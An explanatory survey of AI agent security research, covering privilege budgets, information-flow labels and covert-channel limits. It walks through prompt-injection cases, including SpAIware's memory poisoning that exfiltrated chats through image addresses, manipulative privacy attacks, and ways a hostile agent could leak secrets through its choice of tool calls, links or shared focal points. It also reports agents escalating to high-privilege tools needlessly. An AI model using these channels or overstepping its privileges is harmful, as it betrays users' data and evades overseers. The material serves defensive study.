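Suppose an agent that can read public issues has to fix a failing build in a public repository. The issues are untrusted input, so reading the code uses $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds a second property, and reading and writing together use $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes before asking to write, its recent request raises the rate to about 14. Holding both permissions for another six minutes brings the total to 93 units. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have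 used 240.

The budget refills at a steady rate $r$ up to a fixed capacity. If it reaches zero, the agent loses everything it has borrowed. Because each permission costs at least its own power per minute, the budget limits how much power the agent can hold over time. If $e_t$ is the total power on lease, then over a period of $T$ minutes

$$\int_0^T e_t \, dt \;\le\; B + rT + \Delta$$

where $B$ is the budget at the start and $\Delta$ is any extra that the owner approves along the way. With a capacity of 600 units, a refill of 5 a minute and no extra, the most an agent can hold in an hour is

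$$600 + 5 \times 60 = 900 \text{ unit-minutes}$$

This is equivalent to 15 read permissions, or five write permissions, for the whole hour.

The multipliers lower the practical limit. The agent in the example can always read public issues, so $s_t$ never falls below 1.5 and the limit is 600 unit-minutes. If it also has private data in its context throughout the hour, $s_t$ is 3 and the limit is 300. These limits hold even if the agent ignores its budget, as long as all its access comes through the lending component and withdrawals take effect immediately. If a withdrawal is slow, the agent can go slightly over the limit.

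The bound limits exposure, not harm. The hijacked assistant from the previous section stayed far below the limit, at about 116 unit-minutes, while holding eight private repositories. Power also doesn't measure confidentiality. Reading a password file and reading a lunch menu both count as 1, and only the session's properties distinguish them. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that any permission whose misuse can't be undone either be forbidden by the ceiling or require approval for each use.

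Both the build repair and the hijacking come from a simulation, with numbers that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the model. They leave open how well it would perform with real agents. If an owner sets the budget too low, the agent can't finish its work. A hijacked agent could also use up the budget to block legitimate tasks, and the costs it sees might reveal which resources are sensitive.

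### What agents choose when several tools would do

Elastic least privilege shows the agent the penalty attached to each permission, in the hope that it will choose one with a lower penalty. Agents don't reliably choose lower privileges without help. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test with 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers six simulated tools that can all complete the task, three of them with more privilege than it requires. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the ordinary personnel system or by writing directly to the company's database, which bypasses the usual checks.

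At first, the low-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The main measure is how often an agent uses a high-privilege tool within five turns, before it has tried every low-privilege one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tool failures greatly increased GPT-5.2's use of high-privilege tools. It started with one in only five scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single low-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The errors had nothing to do with privilege, and trying again would have worked, although a person whose usual tool keeps failing might also switch.

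Ordinary safety training didn't fix the problem. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both learned to do so, but one model's rate of unnecessary privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models directly to choose lower privilege worked much better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

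In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, including all three researchers who proposed the elastic design, tried telling agents how much privilege each tool has. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), they ran eight models through the same scenarios. In some runs they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In others they told the agent to follow least privilege, or did both.

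By Yang's measure, labels helped every model that had much room to improve. The rate fell most in Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels giving each tool's response time didn't reduce the rate in any model, so the content of the labels mattered. But the measure doesn't count high-privilege tool use once an agent has tried every low-privilege tool, even though each would have worked on a second attempt. Most of the improvement in Qwen3.5-397B came from agents that tried all three low-privilege tools once and then used a high-privilege one anyway.

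A stricter measure is the share of scenarios that a model completes without using any high-privilege tool:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

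Labels alone had little effect on most of these models, and the instruction had more, perhaps because it told the agent to retry at the same privilege level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low for a different reason. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished.

Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, and they may behave better. The results still suggest that an owner shouldn't give an agent a powerful tool and rely on it to choose a weaker one. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement. Their experiment didn't test the main hope behind the elastic design, because the labels showed fixed costs and no agent had a budget to lose.

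### Asking the user

Most of these systems refer a request to a person when they can't settle it themselves, which works only if the person considers it. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They take this as a sign that people approve broad access so they can get on with their work.

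The figure fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. If 99% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. To test whether people are paying attention, researchers would have to include some harmful requests and count how many users approve. Parkinson and colleagues propose a study of this kind.

Asking less often should help. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, the agent needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. The elastic design combines requests that the budget can't cover into one prompt. In the simulated hijacking, the owner got a single prompt for access to 22 private repositories during a task to summarise issues, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts. The prompt should also be based on the system's own record of the task, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing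 excuse.

Another approach is to predict how the user would answer a permission request. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with various tools. The options ranged from "always share" to "never share". In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't require.

97% of participants at least once approved sharing data that the task didn't need. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they had mistakenly judged them necessary, and about 38% of the time when they had correctly judged them unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive items, and withheld their social security number in 46% of cases where the task needed it.

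The researchers then built a predictor that combines a language model, which is given the user's earlier decisions, with data on what similar users chose. It matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for a user, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised it by 10.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the predictor made only high-confidence predictions and left the other decisions to the user.

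At 85.1% accuracy, the predictor would get every decision right in only about 20% of tasks that involve ten decisions, assuming its errors are independent. It also learns what people choose rather than what a task requires. Even a perfect predictor would copy its user's habit of sharing too much, and would remove the prompt that gives the user a chance to pause. Its best use may be to handle low-risk data, where mistakes matter little, so that users see fewer prompts and have more attention for the rest.

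### From a request to a formal policy

All of these methods would be easier to trust if a program could turn the user's request into a policy and prove that the two match. This is hard because requests, like the instruction "do not share sensitive data", are ambiguous. If a user asks an agent to "reply to Dana and tidy up the thread", the policy must either allow or forbid deleting messages, but it isn't clear from the request whether tidying up includes that. Existing systems can reliably enforce a formal policy, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, those that generate one from ordinary language typically use a language model's translation without checking it.

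The systems researchers suggest looking for a weaker guarantee. Someone would first have to define the terms that requests leave vague, such as which files are sensitive and which websites the user trusts. Restricting how people phrase requests, or which kinds of rule the policy can contain, might then make an automatic check more reliable, though people would lose some of the freedom that makes agents convenient. The translator would also need a known limit on how far its policy can depart from the request. No existing method provides such a limit, and it would have to hold as the user adds instructions and the agent discovers new steps.

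## Why permission to read is not control over where data goes

Even a policy that exactly matched the user's request would leave open the confinement problem, which Lampson (1973) described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. When a customer gives a program confidential input that it needs to do its work, the problem is how to stop the program from passing that input to anyone else. The customer can complain about wrong results, but Lampson points out that a leak generally leaves no sign.

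A dishonest service could save the input in a file for its owner to read later, or send it in a message. An administrator can prevent both by refusing the service permission to write files or send messages. But the owner still has to bill the customer. Suppose a tax program charges about 20 euros, and its owner makes the cents depend on the customer's income, from 20.00 euros in the lowest band to 20.99 in the highest. The bill looks ordinary, but those two digits are enough for the owner to work out which of a hundred income bands the customer is in. Lampson counts the bill as a legitimate channel, because the service has a good reason to send it. He also describes covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information at all, such as how heavily the service loads the computer.

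Taking away the tax program's permission to read the income would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the calculation. Access control determines only whether a program may read the data, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it a "gate."

An agent that summarises a mailbox for a manager needs permission to read the mailbox and permission to email the manager. These permissions also let it send the manager a colleague's medical note, and a monitor that checks only the tool and the recipient can't distinguish the note from a project summary. Schneider's example rule, which forbids sending after reading, would block both. To block only the note, the monitor needs information about where the text came from and who may see it.

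### Eleven attacks on real agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agents and tabulates the security principles each one violated. The table lists information flow failures in all eleven attacks and least privilege failures in six. The paper's discussion also attributes a seventh attack, SpAIware, to excess privilege. In that attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, text planted in a document or web page put malicious instructions into the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by writing them into the address of an invisible image and loading the image. Narrower network permissions could have blocked the image, but restricting what the app could read would not have been practical, because a chat app has to read the conversation.

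The paper does not attribute the other four attacks to excess privilege in either its table or its discussion. These figures don't show how common each kind of failure is in general, because the researchers chose the cases, and all of them involve material from an outsider that changes what the agent does. The paper counts that influence as a failure of information flow in itself, even in the attack on Amp's settings file, where the attacker need not steal any data.

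### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data and carries the labels over to anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted.

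When the system combines two pieces of data, it also has to combine their labels. If only Kim and Lee may read one document, and only Lee and Max may read another, then Lee alone may read a text that draws on both:

$$\{\text{Kim, Lee}\} \sqcup \{\text{Lee, Max}\} = \{\text{Kim, Lee}\} \cap \{\text{Lee, Max}\} = \{\text{Lee}\}$$

The symbol $\sqcup$, read as "join", stands for the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both original labels. For integrity, the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. Adding a source can therefore remove readers or trust, but can't add either.

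FIDES gives a language model's output the joined label of everything in the model's context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used. The surrounding software attaches the label, so the model can't remove it by paraphrasing or encoding a secret.

FIDES can apply two checks before a tool call. The integrity check permits a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality check permits a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. If $R$ is the set of recipients and $S$ the set of permitted readers, the requirement is

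$$R \subseteq S$$

With the confidentiality check alone, a planted instruction could still make the agent delete files, but not send a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The integrity check alone would let the agent send confidential data to anyone, as long as no untrusted text had influenced the call. Costa and colleagues argue that an owner can assume such a release is intentional.

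Costa and colleagues assume the model is trusted, which fails for an agent with harmful aims of its own. Their "trusted" label on a call means only that no untrusted data influenced it, so the call may still be one the user would never have wanted. The confidentiality check doesn't depend on the agent's aims, which makes it more useful to an overseer who can't read the agent's reasoning. But it would still let the draft contract go to the lawyer who also advises the buyer, if the lawyer is on the list of readers.

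### A summary for the manager

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Mira. Ben sent one of the emails to Ana and Mira, and Chen sent them another. An attacker has broken into Chen's account and added a line to Chen's email that tells the agent to forward the top email in Ana's mailbox to an outside address.

The software can infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although other people may have received it since. If it puts both emails straight into the agent's context, the labels are as follows:

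| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | trusted | anyone |
| Ben's email | untrusted | Ana, Ben, Mira |
| Chen's email | untrusted | Ana, Chen, Mira |
| The agent's context after reading both | untrusted | Ana, Mira |
| Whatever the agent writes next | untrusted | Ana, Mira |

If the agent obeys the planted line, both checks block the call, because the context is untrusted and the outside address isn't on the list of readers. But Ana's task fails too, because the integrity check also blocks the message to Mira, which the agent writes in the same untrusted context.

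FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails out of the agent's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context already has, the software stores the data and shows the agent only a variable, which is a name that stands for it. Ana's task then takes three steps:

1. The agent calls the mail tool and receives variables in place of the email texts.
2. It asks a separate model to summarise those variables. This model can read the emails but has no tools. The software stores its summary in a new variable and labels it as untrusted and readable by Ana and Mira.
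3. The agent calls the messaging tool, with Mira as the recipient and the new variable as the message. The software replaces the variable with the summary after the agent has written the call.

The agent wrote the final call in a context that contained Ana's request and the names of variables, but none of the untrusted text, so the call and the recipient are trusted. The message is untrusted, so the strict integrity check would refuse the call. Costa and colleagues allow an owner to relax the check so that only the recipient, and not the message, must be trusted. Mira is a permitted reader, so the summary is then sent. The planted line can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the separate model to return an empty one, but it can't change where the message goes.

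Now suppose there is a third email, which Dev sent to Ana alone. Only Ana may read a summary of all three:

$$\{\text{Ana, Ben, Mira}\} \cap \{\text{Ana, Chen, Mira}\} \cap \{\text{Ana, Dev}\} = \{\text{Ana}\}$$

The confidentiality check now refuses to send the summary to Mira, although that is exactly what Ana asked for.

Variables also don't help if the agent's next step depends on an email's contents. If Ana wants a calendar entry whenever someone asks for a meeting, the agent has to check whether an email contains such a request. If the agent read the email itself, its context would become untrusted. In FIDES, it can instead query the separate model about the email and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no", a limit the software enforces.

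The label records that the answer can only be yes or no. An owner can let such an answer from an untrusted email influence a consequential tool call, while still refusing free text from the same email, because one word leaves no room for a planted instruction. If the answer is yes, the separate model puts the date and names into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without reading it. This does not prevent a stranger from getting a meeting into Ana's calendar by requesting one in an email.

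### What the choice of calls can reveal

The confidentiality check covers the data that a call carries, but an outsider may also learn confidential information from the agent's choice of call. Suppose a company's agent reads a confidential board decision about a merger and then publishes one of two press statements, both already cleared for the public. Neither statement contains the decision. But if the agent publishes statement A when the board has approved the merger and statement B when it hasn't, anyone who knows this can work out what the board decided.

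Goguen and Meseguer defined a standard in 1982 that rules this out. Under noninterference, changing a secret must make no difference to anything an outsider can observe. If $O(s)$ is everything outsiders observe when the secret is $s$ and all else stays the same, then for every pair of possible secrets

$$O(s_0) = O(s_1)$$

The definition concerns pairs of runs because a single run doesn't contain enough information to identify a leak. Suppose the agent publishes statement A. This reveals the board's decision if the agent would have published B after a different decision, but reveals nothing if it would have published A whatever the board decided. The actual run is identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only that run can't tell whether there was a leak.

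A language model may also behave differently each time it runs on the same input. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a version of noninterference that compares the probabilities of what outsiders might observe as the secret varies, and requires them to differ by at most a small distance $\delta$. This covers every way of hiding a secret, including encoding, paraphrasing and splitting it over several messages, because each would change what outsiders see. But a finite number of test runs can't settle whether an agent meets the standard.

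Reviewing an add-on before installing it has a similar limit. Li and colleagues describe an email add-on that includes code and written instructions. The code always sends whatever text the model supplies, and the instructions explain how to compose that text. In a harmless version, the instructions give a fixed template, and in a malicious one, they tell the model to copy a password from its context. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who relies only on the code must reach the same verdict on both. Li and colleagues prove that if the evidence can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, a sound review can't remove the runtime checks for either. Their own system checks each call just before it runs, but they don't claim that it achieves noninterference.

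FIDES doesn't achieve it either. Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels in this way can enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let $g_1$ be the combined effect of the calls that the agent makes when it starts from $d_1$. If $=_L$ means "looks the same to outsiders", explicit secrecy requires

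$$g_1(d_1) =_L g_1(d_2)$$

The calls are the same on both sides, and only the data changes. Noninterference also takes into account that the agent might have made different calls. If $g_2$ is the effect of the calls it would make starting from $d_2$, noninterference requires

$$g_1(d_1) =_L g_2(d_2)$$

The company's agent satisfies explicit secrecy, because the act of publishing statement A looks the same to outsiders whatever the board decided. But it still violates noninterference, since it would have published B if the board had decided differently.

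Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because enforcing noninterference would essentially require banning any call with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read a secret. An agent that had opened one confidential file could then not publish anything for the rest of the task. Web browsers and some phone privacy tools make the same compromise. The formal model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

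The compromise is easier to accept for an agent that might make mistakes than for one that might be hostile. A hostile agent could encode information in which calls it makes and in what order, and an overseer who couldn't read its reasoning would see only a series of permitted calls.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) closes part of this gap by having the agent write its whole plan before any tool runs. The planning language makes every condition explicit, such as "if the board approved the merger, publish A; otherwise publish B". If a step depends on a condition, a checker gives that step the label of the data in the condition, so it would block publication of either statement. In FIDES, the model makes such choices internally, so the only safe assumption would be that every later call depends on the secret. But because SPA's plan is fixed in advance, the agent cannot revise it when a tool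 returns something unexpected.

### The cost in finished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on the AgentDojo benchmark, whose tasks involve a simulated office workspace, travel bookings, a bank and the messaging service Slack. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they found that without checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any.

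The ordinary agent was therefore just as safe as FIDES once it had labels and checks. What FIDES added was the ability to finish more tasks under the checks:

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
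| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. It did worse on travel. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding data brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent rose to 16 points. More recent models may do better still, but a better model won't help with tasks the policy is meant to block, such as reading a bill from a file and following its payment instructions.

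No attacks succeeded, which shows that the checks work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data, such as the text of an email, as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. But an owner doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their instructions, and may trust the wrong source. The tests also didn't include answers restricted to yes or no.

An agent that remembers data from earlier requests needs to keep the data's labels for as long as it keeps the data. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. If the agent's memory stores the number without its label, then on Tuesday the number looks the same as one the user typed in. SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planner only a description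 of the result, such as "details of the Acme invoice".

Girrens and Wang ran SPA with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo and on a version where they had split each task into several requests:

| | Attack success, no label checks | Attack success, label checks | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
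| Several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Turning on the label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented very few attacks. Almost all of the protection came from planning in advance, since a planted instruction can't change a plan that the agent wrote before reading the instruction.

This attack, a false account number on an invoice, hardly tests what the label checks are for. It doesn't need to give the agent any instructions, because the agent's plan to pay the invoice is correct and only the destination of the money is wrong. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA's checks would refuse the payment, but they would also refuse to pay an honest invoice, whose account number comes from outside too. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their tests only weakly cover attacks that stay in memory until a later request.

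### Tracing influence after a run

An auditor can also check after an agent has finished whether untrusted data influenced its calls. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called NeuroTaint that does this. For each sensitive call in an agent's log, NeuroTaint searches for text from an untrusted source, whether copied, partly reworded or completely paraphrased. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained nothing relevant. This roughly follows the comparison of two runs behind noninterference, except that one of the runs is imagined.

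Cai and colleagues built a test of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted data was supposed to influence a sensitive call.

| | Influences detected, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| A rule modelled on FIDES | 108 | 106 |

NeuroTaint detected 37 of the 40 scenarios where untrusted data changed the agent's decision without leaving any text in the call, and the rule detected 17.

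These results are better evidence about NeuroTaint than about FIDES. The rule mostly checks for a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, whereas FIDES itself is designed to block calls and to treat influence as present unless it can be ruled out. The rule flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This may be due to how the researchers set up the rule. They also designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint checks for.

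NeuroTaint doesn't stop leaks, so it may report one only after the data has gone. Ten of its 13 misses involved material that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved later from memory. Cai and colleagues also exclude text that deliberately conceals information, such as with look-alike characters. So NeuroTaint is better suited to finding out how an outsider misled an agent than to catching an agent that is trying to hide what it passes on.

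### Label explosion

Labels become less useful as an agent reads more. Since a model's output must carry the labels of everything in its context, every output may eventually carry every label, a problem known as label explosion. If Ana's agent keeps all her mail in its context, a single email that only she may read prevents it from writing to anyone else, even to answer Ben's question about the office printer.

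Hiding data in variables delays this, because text that never enters the context doesn't add its label. Costa and colleagues also describe an earlier method that finds the messages that influence a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. If the printer answer is much the same without Dev's email, the new version doesn't need that email's label. Nobody has to read the model's reasoning to establish this, because the model wrote the new answer without the email. The method needs extra model runs, though, and the choice of which messages to keep may depend on a secret.

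*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three directions for research. Labels could record how much information an output carries about each source, so that a faint trace counts less than a copy. Researchers could remove or change an input and measure how the agent's actions change. Or they could study the model's internal workings closely enough to build a simpler description of it that ordinary software could track labels through. The third would need a reliable account of those workings, which an overseer doesn't have when the model's reasoning is opaque.

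Designers must also decide how much data each label covers. Conventional software can label a single variable or a whole file, but a model's context is one stream of text that may mix several sources within a sentence. A practical system might label each message or, for an agent that browses the web, all the text from one website. With larger units, one untrusted comment can cause a whole page to be labeled untrusted.

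### Deciding what to release

Even with perfect labels, the system would stop Ana from sending Mira a summary that draws on Dev's email. Ana could remove the email before any model reads it, but the summary might then omit the most important news. To include that news, she needs declassification, an authorised exception that lets specified sensitive information go to a wider audience. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. For example, a user endorses the account number on a genuine invoice by checking it and approving it for one payment.

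It is hard to decide who may grant these exceptions. If the agent can, a hostile or hijacked agent can release any data it can read. If the user has to approve each one, the prompts may become so frequent that people stop reading them. A digital signature can help by showing, for instance, that instructions for using a service came from the company that runs it. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature establishes only where the instructions came from, and the company could still have made a mistake or published something harmful.

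*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) studies privacy leaks when the agent's own model decides what to disclose. It tests an existing defence, a detailed prompt that tells the model to check identities and obtain consent whenever someone requests information. In the main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. Instead of asking, Emily creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's notes. The agent fills in the section and includes Mark's diagnosis. It never starts the consent procedure because it treats the page as joint work, not as a request for information.

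In another attack, Emily makes a page that mixes true and invented records about Mark and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete some records, and its refusals reveal which ones are true. The agent writes nothing confidential, so the leak comes entirely from its choice of actions.

Across three such attacks, the prompted agent leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% under the attacks earlier researchers had found. None of the new attacks used prompt injection.

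Shim and colleagues then moved the decision out of the conversation. Their system, FlowSeal, labels records by where they came from and checks every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the agent has detected a privacy question. When fixed rules can't settle whether to allow a release, FlowSeal has a separate model compare the protected records with the text that the agent wants to send. That model isn't given the conversation, so Emily can't change its result by telling the agent that the page is joint work.

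FlowSeal reduced leaks in the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and kept them between 0% and 3.3% across all tests. Agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack that relies on refusals leaked 34.7% of items under another defence and none under FlowSeal.

These are strong results against outsiders who try to persuade an agent to disclose information. But the study assumes that the agent is trustworthy, and FlowSeal's final decision still depends on a model recognising a secret in the text. An untrustworthy agent could try to pass on Mark's diagnosis in wording that the separate model wouldn't connect with it.

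A fixed exception doesn't have this weakness, but it may allow more than its author intended. If Ana's company allows project summaries to go to managers, the software can check that the text came from the project emails and that Mira is a manager, but not that the text only summarizes the project. If Dev's email also mentions that he is looking for another job, the exception lets the agent tell Mira that too.

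## How much harm a very small leak can do

An agent could reveal whether Dev is looking for another job with a single word, or by choosing between two harmless sentences, because the answer is just yes or no. Lampson advised reducing how much a hidden channel can carry if nobody can close it, but that only helps if a smaller leak does less harm.

### Counting what a choice can carry

Information theory measures a leak by how much it reduces an outsider's uncertainty. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If an agent can do any of $N$ things that an outsider can tell apart, one choice among them carries at most

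$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) caps what a hijacked model can leak in each message by having an engineer count the different outputs that the surrounding software allows.

Suppose an outsider can see only which of 16 tools an agent calls. Each call carries at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so 32 calls could carry a 128-bit encryption key. An agent that makes hundreds of calls in an afternoon could pass on the key without writing it down. An owner working out the worst sequence of actions the agent is permitted to take would therefore have to assume that the key leaks.

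Links can leak data in a similar way. To stop its agents from leaking data in web addresses they make up, OpenAI limits them to addresses that a web crawler has already found. The security blog Embrace The Red welcomed the change in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, but noted that an agent's choice among permitted addresses can still carry data. If an attacker could see which of 1,024 such pages an agent visited, each visit could carry 10 bits, and 13 visits would be enough for the key. OpenAI describes the check as one of several layers of defence.

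### The strategic confinement argument

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a limit on information need not limit harm if the sender can choose what to leak. The setting is again Lampson's service and its bill. The argument has four premises:

1. Some hidden capacity remains. The service's owner has to receive the bill, and the customer can check only that the amount is plausible.
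2. Some fact about the data is small but very damaging, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.
3. The sender can work out which fact that is, and uses the hidden capacity to send it.
4. The receiver already knows which fact to expect, so the channel has to carry only the answer.

If all four hold, narrowing the channel may leave the worst case almost unchanged.

An agent differs from an ordinary program on the third premise, because an agent that understands a record can select the most harmful part to leak. A leaky billing program does not select the customer's credit score over any other part of the record, so an engineer could reasonably expect a small leak from it to contain something unimportant.

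The fourth premise relies on focal points, or Schelling points, from game theory. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't arrange a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Two agents with similar knowledge might likewise both assume that they should report the credit score. This agreement uses none of the channel's capacity, because it exists before either agent sends anything.

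One could object that this is just data compression with a codebook the agents happen to share, and Schroeder de Witt partly accepts this. The classical limits already allow for any code, and they still correctly limit how much information can leak. But we can no longer infer from them that a few bits can do only a little harm.

Researchers already know that the harm a leak does can be out of proportion to the amount of information leaked, and they have measures that weigh a disclosure by what an adversary gains from it. But anyone using such a measure must specify in advance what the adversary values, while these agents can choose whichever fact does the most damage.

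### A diagnosis that holds 0.08 bits

Schroeder de Witt mentions a medical diagnosis as one such fact. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose 1% of patients have a certain disease, and the receiver knows nothing else about the patient in question. The receiver's uncertainty about the diagnosis is

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

The figure is low because someone who always guessed "no" would be right 99% of the time. A one-bit answer is more than enough to remove all of this uncertainty. If the patient's file has 100,000 characters, and English text holds roughly one bit per character, the answer discloses less than a millionth of the file's information. A rule limiting the agent to leaking one bit per patient would look extremely strict but would still allow it to reveal every diagnosis.

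The 0.08 bits are also an average, and the leak reveals far more about some patients than others. The receiver learns about 6.6 bits when a patient has the disease, going from 1% to certainty, but only about 0.014 bits when a patient doesn't, going from 99% to certainty.

Any system that decides by size whether a leak matters can miss a small but harmful one. *GIF* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a model's output reveals about a given part of its input, and to intervene when that amount passes a threshold. If one line of a file contains a diagnosis, the file's owner would need a far lower threshold for that line than for the rest, and would have to know in advance which line it was.

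### When a limit on leakage does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which lets an owner infer limited harm from limited leakage:

- The sender is not strategic, so it doesn't select what to leak for its consequences.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough background to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the uncertainty in the most harmful fact available to them.

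An overseer who can't read an agent's reasoning will struggle to establish that the agent isn't strategic. The second condition is also hard to establish for models that have learned from much the same text. The condition on capacity is more promising, since an engineer can try to check it without knowing the agent's goals. But for the diagnosis, the capacity must be below 0.08 bits, which rules out even one free choice between two messages.

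Even that may not be low enough if the owner measures average leakage. Suppose a hostile agent sends a signal for a random half of the patients who have the disease, and never for anyone else. The agent leaks only about 0.035 bits per patient on average, yet the receiver can be certain that every patient the agent signals has the disease. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt says the channel must carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact, which is the safer requirement.

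Capacity limits work much better when a leak has to be large to do serious harm. If an agent can leak only 4 bits of a 128-bit key, a thief still has $2^{124}$ possible keys to search, which is far too many to try. But the limit needs a wide margin. After a leak of 80 bits, only $2^{48}$ keys remain, or about 280 trillion, and a thief with enough computers could try them all. The limit also has to cover the whole time the agent has access to the key, because a leak of 4 bits a day would reveal the entire key in 32 days.

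A very small leak of private source code also usually does little harm, since a competitor would need a lot of the code. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which one agent can read a project's code but has no network access, while another can search the web but can't read the code. The first agent might mail the second a question about recent research. Whatever the second agent does online, it can't reveal more about the code than the question contained. If every question had to be exactly 100 bytes long, each would carry at most 800 bits, a tiny part of a large program. But 800 bits could still hold six 128-bit keys, so the owner should keep keys out of the code. The length has to be fixed because a varying length would itself carry information, and the owner also has to account for the number and timing of the messages. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

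### Whether the receiver has to collude

In Schroeder de Witt's version, the sender and receiver each reason about what the other will do. But a receiver who merely knows how to interpret the sender's behaviour can learn just as much, as with the two press statements about the merger.

The sender doesn't need to be strategic either if somebody else can steer it. Emily, for example, chose which facts about Mark to test, and Jane's agent revealed the answers by refusing. An owner who wants to rely on the first condition therefore has to show that nobody who can influence the agent is choosing what it leaks.

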